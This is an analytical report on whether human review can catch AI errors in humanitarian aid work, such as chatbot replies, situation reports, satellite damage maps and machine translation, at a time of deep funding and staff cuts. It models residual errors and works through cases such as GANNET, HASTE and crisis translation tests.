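# Human review of AI outputs in understaffed humanitarian work: can it make up for model errors?

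## What is human review of AI in aid work, and what is it expected to do?

Human review of AI outputs, often called "human in the loop", means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, and can change or reject it, before anyone uses it. Humanitarian organisations, which bring food, shelter, health care and information to people caught in wars and disasters, commonly promise this review when they adopt AI tools. The tools make mistakes, and people who depend on aid have little ability to cope with the consequences. Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, argues that aid groups should use AI, but only with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. The reviewer may be a staff member, a volunteer or someone at a partner organisation.

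The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, and the analysis group Data Friendly Space produced a beginner's guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, in May 2026. It defines human-in-the-loop as a continuous cycle in which people "guide, validate, improve, and/or override" AI output before anyone acts on it, at every level of use. This is broad enough to cover almost any human contact with a tool. Outside aid, Helming and Marsh found in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* that guidelines for governments and politicians often tell users to check chatbot outputs without specifying what the check should involve. A narrower meaning of human review is a check before use by someone who can change or reject the output. Its advantage is that one can count how many outputs are checked and how many errors the checks remove.

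### What reviewers check

The outputs range from text messages to satellite maps. Many come from large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting it from patterns in very large amounts of existing text.

- Drafted replies to people seeking information: Signpost, the information service of the International Rescue Committee, or IRC, has piloted AI agents in eight countries, where they support front-line staff and in some places deal with users directly.
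- Situation reports, which summarise needs and relief work in a crisis: Data Friendly Space's *GANNET SituationHub* gathers material automatically from thousands of humanitarian sources, and expert analysts review it.
- Translation: KoboToolbox, a survey platform, transcribes and translates recorded interviews, and UN Women piloted these features in 14 countries, according to Cisco's *How responsible AI is changing the way organizations assess humanitarian needs*, an account by a company that supports the platform.
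- Damage maps: DISHA, a UN initiative, uses AI to compare satellite images from before and after disasters such as the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, as Dawn reported.
- Registration matching: the World Food Programme (WFP) searches its records for people entered twice, a task known as deduplication, and WFP's *Every meal counts* describes a photo-based service that now analyses large volumes of images in seconds.
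- Clinical advice: the closest case is informal use of chatbots in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a volunteer relief network, where one volunteer imagined asking a chatbot about a girl having a seizure because no doctor was near and the journey to one would endanger her life.

The imagined seizure comes from *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers surveyed 89 of the Sudanese volunteers and interviewed 15. It is the hardest case for human review because volunteers ask the model when they can't reach an expert, which also leaves nobody to check the answer. The researchers conclude that war makes generative AI most useful where its outputs are hardest to verify. They recruited through personal networks, so their survey cannot give rates for the whole movement, but the same difficulty would arise wherever an expert is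 out of reach.

IRC reports that Signpost's early AI pilots met quality standards roughly 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but that staff still had to review the responses before sharing them. Signpost had staff to do this. Aid organisations hope that human review will remove the substandard quarter of responses before they are shared, while keeping most of the time saved.

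### One reply, from draft to decision

For example, a woman who has just arrived in a city might message an information service to ask where she can renew her residence papers and what it costs. The model drafts a reply with an address, opening hours, a fee and a kind closing line.

Signpost's four published criteria for a good chatbot response suggest what a reviewer looks for when reading a reply. The reply should be suitable for someone in distress, answer their particular question in simple language, contain nothing unsafe, prejudiced or confidential, and promise no more than the service can do. The last criterion arose because protection officers noticed that the chatbots were giving people orders.

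A reviewer can judge most of this from the text on the screen, but can't tell from it whether the office is still at that address. Signpost's team considered making accuracy a separate criterion but left it out, reasoning that the four it chose covered some of the other factors. A reviewer who used only those four could approve a reply that was warm, clear and modest but factually wrong.

So she checks the draft against another source, such as the office's own notice, a directory that colleagues keep up to date, or a phone call. Then she can approve the reply, edit it (for example, if the fee went up last month), or reject it and write her own. If the woman's message hints at a threat of deportation, she can escalate the case to a lawyer.

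How easy it is to compare an output with its source depends on the type of output. KoboToolbox's *Transcription and translation of audio responses* has the user play the recording while correcting the automatic transcript. *Adjudicating Identities*, a page in the manual for WFP's registration platform SCOPE, tells staff reviewing a possible duplicate to open the case, compare the two face pictures, decide, lock the case and record the verdict. At the Austrian Red Cross, staff check AI-written summaries of reports on the countries that asylum seekers come from. They have found and corrected details the model had invented, according to *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research, information management* (Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, 2026). In all these cases the reviewer can consult the original, but a damage map may have to be checked against a street that nobody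 can reach for days.

### Before, during or after use

Besides approving each output before use, people can monitor a running system or audit it. In monitoring, outputs go out unchecked, and someone steps in when an alert or a complaint points to a problem. In an audit, someone judges a sample of past outputs. The British government's chatbot, an example from outside aid, has both. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated tracking that flags possible problems for human review and, separately, expert analysis of conversation logs. An example of sampling in aid comes from a research evaluation of AI-written situation reports. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) drew ten question-and-answer pairs at random from each of 13 humanitarian events and evaluated the 130 answers.

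Approval, monitoring and audits differ in whom they can still help. Approval can stop a wrong address before the woman who asked for it sets out. Monitoring comes too late for her but may protect people who ask the next week. An audit shows how often the model is wrong, which is useful, but it helps the people in the sample only if staff go back and contact them.

Real systems mix these arrangements, which a general promise of "human oversight" can obscure. After its early pilots, IRC set out to build agents that respond directly once they have proven reliable, with monitoring of every deployment. That may be a sound decision, but monitoring is a weaker check than approval. In SCOPE, matching software scores each new registration against the existing ones and sorts it as unique, duplicate or in need of a human decision. According to WFP's *Biometric Deduplication*, the software automatically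 accepts a registration as unique if it scores below 96. Staff review only the cases the software refers to them, so at this stage they do not see errors among the registrations accepted automatically.

What happens when the reviewer does nothing also matters, though it usually gets too little attention. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives its volunteers seven days to approve, edit or reject a machine translation of a help article. *How does Machine Translation work on SUMO?* explains that if they miss the deadline, the translation goes live, though they can still edit it. This is reasonable for browser help. In an understaffed aid team, the same default would let outputs go out unreviewed whenever there were too few reviewers. If the team required approval first, those outputs would have to wait until someone could review them.

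### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need time, because without it they can only skim. Utkar (2026) observes in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* that validation takes time and expertise, and that both are scarce in emergencies. He is a writer at the AI organisation Omdena and draws on its projects. Staff cuts further reduce the time and expertise available.

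The reviewer also needs to know the subject, the place and the language. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy advises organisations to match the reviewer to the decision, because a water and sanitation officer, a protection specialist and a data analyst will each catch different things. In Sudan, the necessary knowledge can be very local and recent. One volunteer told Ali and colleagues that changing prices and exchange rates can alter the cost of a project within a week. Another explained that many people in the north-west, along the border with Chad, do not understand Arabic. An Arabic-speaking reviewer in a distant office could approve a fluent Arabic notice without realising that its prices are out of date or that many of the people it is meant for cannot understand it.

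A reviewer also needs an independent source to check the output against. In retrieval-augmented generation, an LLM writes its answer from documents that it fetches for the question, and the reviewer can open them. This is a good way to check whether the model summarised the documents faithfully, but it is little help in judging whether they are true. Alternatives Humanitaires recounts that after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, GANNET took in media that reviewers later identified as government propaganda. Comparing an accurate summary of that propaganda with its source would reveal no error. Ali and colleagues add that in a fast-moving war the relevant facts may not yet exist in any document. The reviewer then needs to check with a person on the spot, if anyone can reach one.

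Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to override the model. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy warns that people will not override a tool if doing so feels risky, bureaucratic or discouraged. It recommends that organisations record every override and name a person accountable for every AI-informed decision. Both measures are sensible, though they can conflict. A record of overrides shows where the model fails, but a junior reviewer may see it as a record of her disobedience. And if she is accountable but lacks time to check the outputs, she takes the blame for errors she had little chance to catch.

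One person rarely meets all these conditions. In the Emergency Response Rooms, one volunteer may know the field, another may have the device and the connection, and a third may be responsible for checking the output. Legal advice services are also short-staffed and have a similar problem. A junior adviser can use an AI tool called Caddy to answer a client's question, and a supervisor reviews the answer. Stanford Law School describes supervisors who already faced an overwhelming number of queries from trainees. Caddy may reduce the time each query takes, but supervisors, who are scarce, still have to approve the answers.

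The Academy's guide ends with a sample checklist of eleven questions to ask before acting on an AI output. Some are about the individual output, such as whether anyone has verified it against trusted sources. Others are about the tool or the organisation, such as who trained the model and on what data. A reviewer with many drafts to check cannot answer these again for each one, so someone has to settle them before the first draft arrives.

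### Two ways to misjudge an output

Even a reviewer who has everything she needs can trust an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring sound AI advice. Utkar sees a risk of both when teams lack clear information about a model's confidence and limitations. His view is a practitioner's judgement from aid work, while most measurements of automation bias come from experiments in other settings.

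### Counting the errors that remain

A simple count makes the promise of human review testable. Suppose that a model produces N outputs and that a share e of them is wrong. Three more quantities describe the review:

- coverage, c: the share of outputs that a person reviews;
- catch rate, d: the share of wrong outputs, among those reviewed, that the reviewer detects and corrects;
- spoiling rate, w: the share of sound outputs, among those reviewed, that the reviewer makes wrong.

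The remaining errors are the wrong outputs still in use after the review:

remaining errors = N·e·(1 − c·d) + N·(1 − e)·c·w

The first term covers the N·e outputs that were wrong from the start. Review removes a fraction c·d of them, because a reviewer has to see an error before she can catch it. The second term covers the errors that review introduces. Automation bias lowers d. Under-reliance can raise w when a reviewer replaces a good draft with a worse one. If her version is equally good, she loses only time.

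In an illustrative case, a model produces 1,000 replies, and a quarter are wrong (e = 0.25). A person reviews every reply (c = 1), catches 80% of the errors (d = 0.8) and spoils 2% of the correct replies (w = 0.02). She corrects 200 of the 250 wrong replies and spoils 15 of the 750 correct ones. That leaves 65 errors, compared with 250 without review. The assumed 25% error rate resembles that of Signpost's early pilots, though a reply can miss a quality standard without being factually wrong.

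The gain from review depends heavily on the model's error rate. Each review removes e·d errors on average and adds (1 − e)·w, for a net reduction of 0.185 errors per review in this example. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 replies from a model that is wrong only 2% of the time, she corrects 16 of the 20 errors but spoils about 20 sound replies, so the total rises from 20 errors to about 24. A better model therefore requires a more careful reviewer, or at least one who leaves sound drafts alone.

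A reviewer does not know in advance which outputs are flawed, so she has to check the sound ones too. In the first example, 1,000 checks remove a net 185 errors, or more than five checks for each error avoided. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy claims that checking always takes less time than would be lost by acting on a flawed finding. This is plausible for a single finding already known to be flawed, but it may not hold once the time spent checking sound outputs is counted. Whether review is a good use of a nurse's or caseworker's time depends on the error and on what else she would have done.

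The formula is crude in other ways. It assumes that reviewers are as likely to check a wrong output as a sound one, but a team that can guess which outputs are doubtful will catch more errors by checking those first. It uses one catch rate for every kind of error and every hour of the day. It also ignores delay, so a sound reply that waits two days for approval still counts as sound.

Above all, it counts every error equally, regardless of harm. A clumsy phrase counts as much as a wrong address. In a registration list, a missed duplicate, which may give one household two rations, counts as much as a false match, which may leave a household with none.

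## Which model errors can a reviewer see?

A single catch rate, d, averages over errors that differ greatly in how easy they are to notice. A reviewer will probably notice within seconds that a reply gives two different fees for the same permit, but she may never notice that a damage map lacks a village. If a share h of the errors leaves no trace in the material she has, her catch rate cannot exceed 1 − h, however careful she is. In an illustrative batch of 250 wrong replies with h = 0.3, she would miss at least 75. Extra time would help her catch those only if she used it to get new information.

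It therefore makes sense to sort failure modes, the recurring ways a model goes wrong, by what a reviewer needs to detect them.

| What the reviewer needs | Errors she can then detect | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Contradictions, a cold or bossy tone, an answer to a different question | Read it |
| The cited source | A figure from the wrong document, an invented detail | Open the document and find the passage |
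| Local knowledge | Propaganda, loaded terms, advice that would endanger someone | Know the context, or ask someone who does |
| Independent data | A village missing from a map, a wrong forecast | Get a second image, a list of villages or a report from the field |

Checking tends to take longer further down the table, from seconds of reading to days of travel. Which row an error belongs in also depends on the reviewer. An analyst from Mandalay may recognise propaganda immediately, while a colleague abroad would need an hour of research and might not think to do it.

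### The GANNET SituationHub cases

Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* gives the most detailed account of such errors from aid work. It covers Data Friendly Space's GANNET SituationHub, which uses retrieval-augmented generation to summarize sources that people have chosen.

After the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, the system took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis updates in wording and layout. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, a UN team that maps and shares data about the country, flagged it during a manual review. Data Friendly Space staff then overrode the ingestion and kept the material out of the analysis meant for response decisions. By then the propaganda had already entered the system's analytical output, though apparently no one had acted on it. Detecting it took knowledge of Myanmar's media and politics. Mahanta and Johnson describe the removal of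 this content, but they say such systems still need a filter for disguised disinformation. The unit was also outside the organisation that built the tool, and many aid teams have no such partner.

In another case GANNET cited a UNICEF appeal document for information that came from a similar report about Cameroon, because the system had ingested and tagged the documents incorrectly. According to the account, analysts pass such errors to the technical team, which adjusts the system, but it does not include who noticed this one or at what stage. A reviewer with no special knowledge of either country should have been able to catch the error by looking for the information in the cited document. Checking only that there was a citation and that UNICEF is a reliable source would have missed it.

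GANNET's early output on the Occupied Palestinian Territories had problems with vocabulary because sources aligned with different sides use different terms. Some write "occupation forces" where others write "Israeli military", and some use charged words such as "martyrs". A summary can copy any of these words faithfully, so the reviewer has to know how people on each side will read them. Analysts edited the text by hand before publication and worked with the technical team to change the system's instructions and its selection of sources. The team also decided not to name certain organisations, to protect staff and keep access to people in need. Mahanta and Johnson admit that this sacrifices some accuracy. It also makes review harder, because a reader who doesn't know the policy can't tell whether a name was left out deliberately or the model missed it.

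GANNET also repeatedly merged Gaza and the West Bank into a single description. Gaza faced an acute emergency, while the West Bank had different kinds of problems. The combined text made conditions in Gaza look less severe and misrepresented needs in the West Bank. Each sentence could have been true of one of the two territories, but someone who knew them would have seen the problem. It is unclear from the account who noticed it, or whether merged reports had already reached readers. The technical team reconfigured the system to work by governorate, a smaller administrative area. This is a better repair than editing one report because it applies to every later one.

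All of this comes from the developer, whose account includes only errors that somebody caught. The cases are good evidence that reviewers with the right knowledge can catch subtle errors, but they don't show how often this happens, because the account doesn't give the number of outputs reviewed or errors missed.

### Why omissions are the hardest to catch

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to spot than false statements. She can look up a false statement, but when a model leaves something out, every sentence on the screen may be true, and nothing prompts her to check. To find the gap, she must already know what should be there or go back through the full material. If a model summarises 40 interviews, for example, she can check one claim by finding one passage. But to check that the summary left out nothing important, she has to read all 40 interviews, which is the work the model was supposed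 to save.

Models also seem to leave out some things more than others. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) draw on their continuing evaluation of LLMs that analyse interviews and similar material. The models do reasonably well with needs that people state directly, such as hunger or shelter, but less well where fear, stigma or culture shapes what people say, as with discrimination, protection concerns and physical safety. If a summary listed only food and shelter needs, a reviewer couldn't tell from it that several women had spoken indirectly about danger on the way to the water point. Vinck and Pham want people with contextual knowledge to review all such analysis, with records of the inputs as well as the outputs. The inputs matter most here, because even an expert can't tell from a summary alone what testimony it left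 out.

Numerical models have a similar problem. Utkar describes forecasting tools that combined conflict, displacement and food data to compare districts. Some of the areas with the weakest data were also among the most vulnerable, and the tools sometimes gave them lower risk scores than conditions there warranted. Analysts therefore flagged districts with poor data for closer review. This remedy is sensible and takes little effort, because it shows reviewers where data is missing, which a "low risk" label would not.

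In the Australian wildfire projects that Utkar describes, responders found false alarms by verifying alerts in the field, but checking alerts cannot reveal a fire that the model missed. For a flood forecast, independent data may not even exist at the time of review. The reviewer can compare the forecast with another one or ask people who know the river, but otherwise she learns of a missed flood only when it arrives.

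### Damage maps and field validation

Satellite damage maps have been tested more than most AI tools in aid, and the tests show that the errors a reviewer can see depend heavily on what the reviewer compares the maps with. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that human experts still draw most rapid damage maps by interpreting images, and that automated models still have difficulty with disasters and regions that were not in their training data.

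Microsoft's platform HASTE avoids part of this difficulty by training a new model for each disaster. An analyst labels some examples on the post-disaster image, the model classifies the rest, and the platform attaches the results to building outlines from existing maps (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026, *HASTE*). To validate the map, an analyst labels a sample of buildings in the image herself and compares her labels with the model's to calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of buildings marked as damaged that really are damaged. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of damaged buildings that the model marked.

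After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, validation samples gave 96% recall and 82% precision in Black River, and 86% and 71% in Montego Bay. In St. Elizabeth parish, precision was 91% but recall was only 76%, so the map missed about a quarter of the damaged buildings in the sample. These results are useful for maps that have to be ready within days. As Robinson and colleagues acknowledge, however, such figures mostly measure agreement with an expert who reads the imagery. If a house has an intact roof over collapsed floors, the expert and the model will both label it undamaged, and it will count as correctly classified.

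The figures also exclude buildings hidden by clouds, which covered 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in the Black River images. The 96% recall therefore applies to less than half of the buildings there. HASTE marks the hidden buildings as unknown, so a reviewer can at least see where the map has no information.

In field validation, people visit a sample of buildings and compare what they find with the map. The sample has to include buildings that the map shows as intact. A team that visits only those marked as damaged can find false alarms and estimate precision, but it cannot estimate recall because it never sees the damaged buildings that the map missed. A short-staffed team can easily make this mistake, because it will naturally go where the map shows damage. In one of the few field comparisons in the *HASTE* report, made after a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, precision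 was 86% and recall was 80%.

A test in Turkey gave a much worse result. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) examined two AI damage maps of the February 2023 earthquakes, one from Microsoft and one from Google and the World Food Programme, in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*. They could check 38 hospitals and dialysis centres. Each map identified three of the seven damaged facilities, a sensitivity of 42.9%. False alarms were rare. Microsoft's map correctly marked 94% of the undamaged facilities, and the other map 97%. With only seven damaged facilities, the sensitivity is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 10% to 82%).

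Microsoft's map identified all three damaged hospitals but none of the four damaged dialysis centres. The researchers had established the hospital damage from satellite images, whereas for the dialysis centres they had ground reports from the Turkish Nephrological Institute. The map may have done better on the hospitals because it was checked against another overhead view. The researchers consider it a likely reason that dialysis centres are smaller and closer to other buildings, and the numbers are too small to separate the two explanations. Still, anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for a damage map should say which kind of evidence it is based on.

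Some of the missed damage was severe. Ramachandran and colleagues found 11 misjudgements of damage among the facilities whose images they inspected, and six involved buildings that had collapsed completely. The model may not recognise a heap of rubble as a building. Robinson and colleagues add that their method does not attribute rubble outside a building's outline to that building. Microsoft's map of Turkey sometimes merged several small buildings into one outline, so damage to any one of them made up a smaller share of the outlined area. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) could not detect any of the scattered damage from an earthquake in Mexico in free satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres. Human interpreters could not see it at that resolution either, so a reviewer checking the same images could not have caught what was missed.

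Whole settlements can also be missing from the output. The faster of HASTE's two methods scores only buildings that are already in the outline data. Shelters that displaced people put up after the outlines were drawn have no entry, so they can't be marked as damaged or even as unknown. A reviewer needs a recent image, a register of sites or a call to someone in the area to find them.

A map can also show real damage and give the wrong cause. Three days after the Myanmar earthquake, the EU's Copernicus programme published a map of the village of Pa Du and attributed its destruction to the earthquake. Open-source investigators on X objected that the village had burned earlier. EBU Spotlight's *Copernicus map of damage in Myanmar village after earthquake raises questions* cites NASA records of large fires there in 2023 and a June 2024 image in which many of the buildings were already badly damaged.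 Nothing suggests that AI made this map, but the case is relevant because the image of the ruined village was accurate, and people used older images and knowledge of the war to correct the stated cause after publication.

Field evidence often arrives late. A member of the Myanmar Information Management Unit told the UN Development Programme (UNDP) that damage to roads and communications after the earthquake made it hard to reach many areas or get timely reports from them. In the meantime, a team with two maps can compare them. The two Turkish maps agreed only modestly, and for the Venezuelan earthquakes of 2026, Microsoft's team recorded where overlapping images gave conflicting results so that others could review those buildings. Comparing maps takes little effort and shows reviewers where to look again, but it can't reveal an error when both maps miss the same building.

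### Translations the reviewer cannot read

A reviewer who does not read Tigrinya cannot spot even a contradiction or an insulting tone in a text translated into Tigrinya. When messages are translated into her own language, she can read the result, but she may judge it by its style. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites earlier user studies in which clumsy wording reduced trust in machine translation more than errors of meaning did. She is therefore more likely to accept a fluent mistranslation than an awkward but accurate sentence.

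Current machine translation systems are weakest when translating from English, the direction that aid staff find hardest to check. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested five commercial systems on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages, with the latest tests in May and June 2026. They scored each translation by its overlap with a human one. Scores were generally lower from English than into it, especially for languages with little digital text. The systems had problems throughout with Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde and Kanuri, which are spoken in and around South Sudan and northern Nigeria. An organisation may therefore understand incoming messages fairly well while sending out poorly translated instructions.

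In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) found the same imbalance in open models that an organisation could run on its own computers. They also found that a translation could look adequate yet change how urgent a message seemed. When one of these models rated the urgency of the same scenario in different languages, its labels sometimes ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical", while human assessors were consistent. The models were small and are no longer new, so the effect may differ in size in the best current systems.

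Overlap scores do not measure what share of messages contain a harmful error. The hospital study *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* comes closer because it assessed clinical consequences. AI translations were largely comparable to professional ones in Spanish but inferior in Somali, Vietnamese and Simplified Chinese, and outside Spanish a high proportion of the errors or affected texts were clinically important. Error rates vary too much with the language, the direction of translation and the subject for any single rate from this research to apply to an aid message in Kanuri.

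Reviewers who can't read a translation may still judge it better with the right aids. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. The participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Software that highlighted suspected errors did not significantly improve their decisions, but back-translation, in which a system translates the text back into English, did. A table of questions with answers from the original and from the back-translation helped even more. The experiment was outside aid work and used a language that machines handle well.

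Back-translation can hide omissions, too. In tests with planted errors, *AskQE* (2025) used an LLM to judge whether each error was still identifiable after the text had been translated back into English. The LLM judged 86.6% of omissions identifiable. In the other 13.4%, a reviewer comparing the two English texts would find no sign of what the foreign reader was missing.

A better solution may be a reviewer who reads the target language, even without knowing English. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) analysed 333 errors that evaluators had reported and judged that 325 were detectable from the translation alone. This is encouraging for aid teams, since a community volunteer who reads Pashto may be easier to find than a professional translator. But the count includes only reported errors, and evaluators might miss a warning that was left out without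 an obvious gap.

A reviewer who knows the language can still miss dangerous advice. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports a project in which eight linguists made 655 evaluations of how three AI models answered refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. One Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. To recognise the danger, a reviewer has to know that contacting the embassy could put someone who fled the government at risk.

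Another question came from a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor because they had no legal papers. The models listed herbal remedies in every run outside English. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes refused and urged medical care instead. A manager who tried the tool only in English could see this safeguard and have no reason to suspect that Pashto speakers lacked it. An automated judge was a poor substitute for the linguists. It found disparities in tone and empathy in 159 cases, compared with the linguists' 241, and in several instances it reported a safety warning that the answer did not contain.

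An organisation can measure these problems before it uses a tool, but measuring them also takes staff. ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* describes a trial of automatic translation from Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian into English on the UN's main platform for humanitarian reports. Staffing changes and a wider reorganisation ended the trial before the team had finished testing.

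### When the software acts

In the cases so far, a person could check the output before using it. Software agents can remove that opportunity, because they are programs in which a model chooses a series of steps and carries them out through other software, for example by sending messages or changing records. GANNET's analysts could edit a report because somebody still had to publish it. If an agent had compiled the Myanmar report and then redirected supplies based on it, the propaganda would have influenced where supplies went before anyone at the Information Management Unit read the report.

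An agent can also turn a visible error into an omission. For example, it might lose the urgency of a woman's message in translation, classify her case as routine and close it. Staff who look at the list of open cases would see nothing wrong, because hers is no longer on it. A person who compared the translation with the original might have caught the mistake, but the agent classified the case without that check.

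Simpler automation can have a similar effect. In the same pilot, ReliefWeb worked on extracting key figures from reports so that other services could use them without anyone reading the full document. This would save a lot of work, but it would also remove the surrounding text, where a reader might notice that a figure referred to the wrong country or year. The feature never went into use, and the team said it would first have to resolve questions of consistency and validation.

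Designers can restore the opportunity for review by making an agent stop before it sends, changes or deletes anything. The pause helps little if the screen shows only "Close this case?" and a button. Reviewers need the original message, the translation and the reason for the classification, or they can judge only the output. The pause also needs to come before any step that nobody can undo. Staff can correct a wrong address with a second message, but a correction will not protect a refugee whose details an agent has already given to the embassy of the country she fled.

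## How much reviewing can a short-staffed field team do?

The number of outputs a team can check in a day is the time its reviewers have divided by the time each check takes. Since 2025, aid organisations have lost many of the people who could do this checking. It is much harder to find out how long each check takes than to find out about these losses.

### Money and jobs lost since 2025

Humanitarian funding fell by 20% in 2025, to $33.3 billion, its lowest level in a decade, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Global humanitarian aid falls to decade low as donor funding shrinks*. The figure comes from the yearly funding report of ALNAP, a research network that studies how well humanitarian aid performs. The United States and Germany account for nearly nine-tenths of the drop, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary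 of the ALNAP report. Several European powers also cut official development aid, which pays for long-term projects as well, by between 9% and 17% in 2025, according to figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited in El País's *La sangría del sector humanitario liquida decenas de miles de puestos* (2026).

The shortage continued in 2026. By November, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for the year, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026). It is asking for less for 2027, $7.1 billion, although the number of displaced people remains near its record high.

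ALNAP's *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025) counted more than 31,000 job losses announced in 2025, using public statements from eight UN agencies, eight international charities and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). UNHCR announced 5,000 cuts, the ICRC announced about 3,000, and Save the Children International said its restructuring would affect 2,300 employees, according to El País. The total leaves out local organisations, but it may also include posts that survived, because some charities announced cuts early in the year and revised them when part of the US funding returned.

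ALNAP's later report, *State of the Humanitarian System 2026*, has a broader estimate. Jennifer Doherty, one of its authors, said that the sector lost up to 23% of its jobs in 2025. The Bosnian broadcaster Federalna's *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026) relays the number from The Guardian. In February 2026 Doherty told El País that the losses would probably continue through the year.

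A team with fewer staff does not necessarily have fewer reviewers per output, because its workload may also have changed. The humanitarian system reached 64 million fewer people in 2025 than in 2024, according to Federalna, so some workloads may have shrunk. Others may have grown, since people whose clinic or food programme has closed have new questions. The job figures are not enough to show whether reviewing has become harder, because they include neither the number of outputs in each team nor the number of people in that team free to check them.

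### Which posts went

The staff losses fell heavily on people with knowledge that reviewers need, which affects the kinds of errors teams can still catch.

The staff shortage is clearest among analysts. ALNAP describes a massive loss of dedicated analytical staff in 2025, though it gives no total. Staff at the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which tracks displaced people, reported that the American cuts had seriously affected around half of its operations. An analyst might notice that an AI-written situation report took a displacement figure from the wrong month, and an enumerator, who collects survey data in the field, might know that the village it refers to has since emptied.

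Field offices closed as well. According to ALNAP, UNHCR reduced its presence in around 185 locations and moved functions to capital cities, and OCHA, the UN office that coordinates emergency relief, reportedly went from 16 sub-offices in Colombia to four. A reviewer in the capital can still read a draft and open its sources, but she is less able to send a colleague to see whether a clinic is open or a building is still standing.

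Local organisations had fewer reserves and were affected early. In a survey by the Somali NGO Consortium, 95% of local and national organisations had laid off staff by October 2025, and 75% had closed field offices or project sites. Among international charities in Somalia, the shares were 68% and 47%. ALNAP's sources suggest that international organisations dismissed their national staff first, because those staff ran the American-funded programmes that shut down. According to the Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less*, 94% of humanitarian staff work in their own countries. They are more likely than colleagues abroad to read the language of an outgoing message or recognise a loaded political term. None of these sources shows how many of the dismissed staff had ever reviewed an AI output, so the effect on review is an inference from what their jobs required.

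For protection, meaning work to keep people safe from violence, abuse and exploitation, the evidence is more about lost services than lost staff positions. The Alliance for Child Protection in Humanitarian Action's *The Impact of Funding Cuts on Children and their Protection* draws on 401 practitioners in 68 countries, who describe reduced coverage of case management and psychosocial support. ALNAP reports that referral routes for survivors of gender-based violence have collapsed in some places. These losses limit what review can achieve even where a reviewer remains. A reviewer may notice that a chatbot's cheerful reply missed a threat in a woman's message, but she still needs a caseworker to refer the woman to.

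The cuts also affect the independent data that reviewers check outputs against. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs an open platform for crisis data, estimates that 68% of the data it tracks for 22 humanitarian operations is available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier. Up-to-date data became scarcer in 11 of the 20 sub-categories the centre follows, according to its *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* (2026). The overall fall is small given the size of the cuts, and the centre credits this to short-term measures and a rapid change of priorities.

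Those measures may not last. IOM's displacement tracking supplies data for up to 95% of recent UN response plans, and at the end of 2025 three quarters of its 80 active operations faced possible closure during 2026 unless they found more money, according to ALNAP. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data* (Heilprin, October 2026) still described monitoring systems, assessments and institutional records as at risk. If the latest survey of a district is a year old, a reviewer who checks an AI summary against it may approve an outdated figure.

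### More AI use, with little known about the checking

AI use spread while staff numbers fell. The best-known figures come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) reports 2,539 responses from 144 countries and territories, collected in May and June 2025. The follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), reports 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries in January 2026.

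| Share of respondents | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI tools for work | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Use them daily or weekly | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| Have received AI training from their organisation | 31.6% | 34.0% |
| Consider themselves expert users | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Say their organisation has a formal AI policy | 21.8% | 23.3% |
| Say AI is widely integrated in their organisation | 7.8% | 9.0% |
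| Believe AI has improved efficiency | 46.9% | 64.6% |
| Use AI agents | not asked | 29.8% |

These figures are not estimates for all aid workers, because respondents chose to take part and the organisers recruited them through their own networks, social media and newsletters. The 2025 report says this probably attracted people with better digital skills and a more positive view of technology than the wider workforce. Only about 12% of the 2026 respondents had also taken the first survey, so part of any change between the columns may come from a different mix of people. Among those who answered twice, daily AI use rose from 44.5% to 58.7%, but they are probably keener on AI than most.

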